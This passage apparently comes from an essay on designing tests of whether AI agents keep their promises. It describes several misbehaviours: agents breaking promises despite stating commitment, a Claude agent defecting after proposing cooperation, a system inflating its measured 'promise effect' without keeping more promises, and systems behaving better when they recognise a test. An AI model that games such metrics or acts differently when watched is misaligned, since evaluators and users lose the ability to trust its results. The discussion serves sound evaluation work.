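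| Repair | Lets a promise fail while the creditor can still use some help | Whether the system does what it still owes |

Restraint is the easiest part to test, because an evaluator can detect an empty commitment on the day the system makes it. As Tang and colleagues point out, other gaps between words and actions appear later, after the system has made a promise it could have kept.

Testing whether a system remembers a promise requires the opposite setup from testing whether it resists the temptation to break one. In the repeated games, the prompt for the final choice showed each agent its own announcement again, so forgetting can't explain why agents broke their word. This is the right way to test temptation, but it doesn't test memory. A memory test should keep the promise out of view and give the system nothing to gain by breaking it. If a tester combined the two and the system failed,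 nobody would know whether to fix how it records its promises or how it prioritizes them.

How much an assistant will sacrifice to keep a promise is better shown as a curve than as a single rate. Suppose, in another invented case, that without a promise an assistant gives up the server half the time when doing so delays its own job by two hours. Once it has promised, it gives up the server half the time when the delay is ten hours. The promise has then raised the delay it accepts half the time by about eight hours, which users could compare with the delays in their own work.

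More tolerance isn't always better. If a hospital needs the server in an emergency, the assistant should break its promise and explain why. The test should include a few cases like this, where a sensible promiser would break the promise, and count keeping it as an error.

Notice is harder to score automatically than consultation. In the experiment on standing, a language model judged whether the assistant had consulted the creditor and whether it had reported dropping the promise. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model's agreement with a human annotator was 0.94 for consulting but only 0.64 for reporting. People should therefore check a sample of the notices.

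Two games in *From Apology to Action* show that an agent's messages reveal little about repair. In one, GPT-5.5 expressed a wish to rebuild trust, and both players then cooperated. In the other, Claude proposed that both players cooperate, then defected while its opponent cooperated. The two agents would have received similar scores if judged only by their messages.

### Gaming the test

Evaluators should be able to use the restraint results to detect an assistant that avoids making promises to protect its record, and the promise effect to detect one that promises only what it would do anyway.

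A system can increase its promise effect without keeping more promises. System B could raise its effect from 30 points to 90 by never leaving the server free unless it had promised to, which would make things much worse for the other departments. A developer who trained a system to maximize the promise effect might get this behavior. Testers should therefore always publish both rates along with the difference, and developers shouldn't train on the difference alone.

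Systems' own statements about how committed they are seem to be of little use as evidence, though asking for them would be much easier than testing behavior. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model rated agents' statements of commitment to following their rules, from 1 to 5. Every agent scored at least 4 in every run, but under pressure the agents broke the rules in 6.2% of runs with the model GLM, 5.5% with DeepSeek and 2.9% with Gemma. Because the statements hardly varied, they couldn't help predict which runs would fail. More specific questions, such as asking an agent to recall the policy for a particular situation, might work better, but the experiment didn't include any.

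Testers also can't rely on another model to read the conversation and predict what will happen. When Zhang and colleagues' models could read what people had said before those people made their choices, the models' accuracy rose from 76% to 95% in rounds where people kept their word but fell from 65% to 17% in rounds where they broke it. The models too often predicted that people would keep their promises. Those promises came from people, but a model with the same bias would be a poor judge for testing AI agents.

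### Systems that recognize a test

*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reran Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment under a double-blind procedure to test whether people had kept their promises out of concern for their reputation with the experimenter. The new data were statistically indistinguishable from the old, so being observed was probably not the reason.

Testers can't easily copy this procedure, because they normally record everything an AI system does, and the system may notice signs that its situation is artificial. In the games they use, Shi and colleagues tell the model that it is in "a strategic game". A better test would use ordinary work, with realistic names and files, and would vary how obvious it is that the work is a test. If a system keeps 90% of its promises when the signs are obvious and 60% when they are faint, the lower figure is the better guide to how it will behave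 in use. Logs of real promises would also help, although those promises aren't randomly assigned.

Subtracting the two rates only partly protects against systems that behave better when tested. If a system behaves better in every test, both rates rise, and the difference may stay about the same or shrink as they approach 100%. But a system might recognize tests of promise-keeping in particular. Suppose system A left the server free in 90% of the promised cases only when it detected such a test. Its test results would match system B's, and users would discover the difference only when they needed the server.

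### What the results can show about motives

A large promise effect shows that promising changed what the system did, but not why. The system might give weight to its word, respond to the creditor's expectations, try to stay consistent with its earlier text, or avoid a penalty it has learned to associate with broken promises. The switch checks whether the creditor's expectations influence the system, release separates commitment from consistency with earlier text, and removing penalties within the test helps detect penalty avoidance. But a tester can't remove the system's training, which may have rewarded promise-keeping thousands of times.

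Human motives are no easier to isolate. Vanberg pointed out that people who keep their word for its own sake may also do it to avoid guilt. His experiment separated two possible triggers for that guilt, disappointing someone and breaking a promise. An evaluator of AI systems can similarly test which changes in the situation alter the behaviour, without settling whether the system has anything like a conscience.

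Reading a system's written plans doesn't solve this problem. Shi and colleagues call the premeditation in their repeated games "self-reported" because a private plan is also text the model generated, and it may not reflect what produced the choice.

Every test also has a limit, and a system could behave like Trifonov just beyond it. If an assistant keeps its promises whenever breaking them would save it up to ten hours, a tester can report that result and the test conditions. But the result is weak evidence about whether the assistant would break a promise to save a month.
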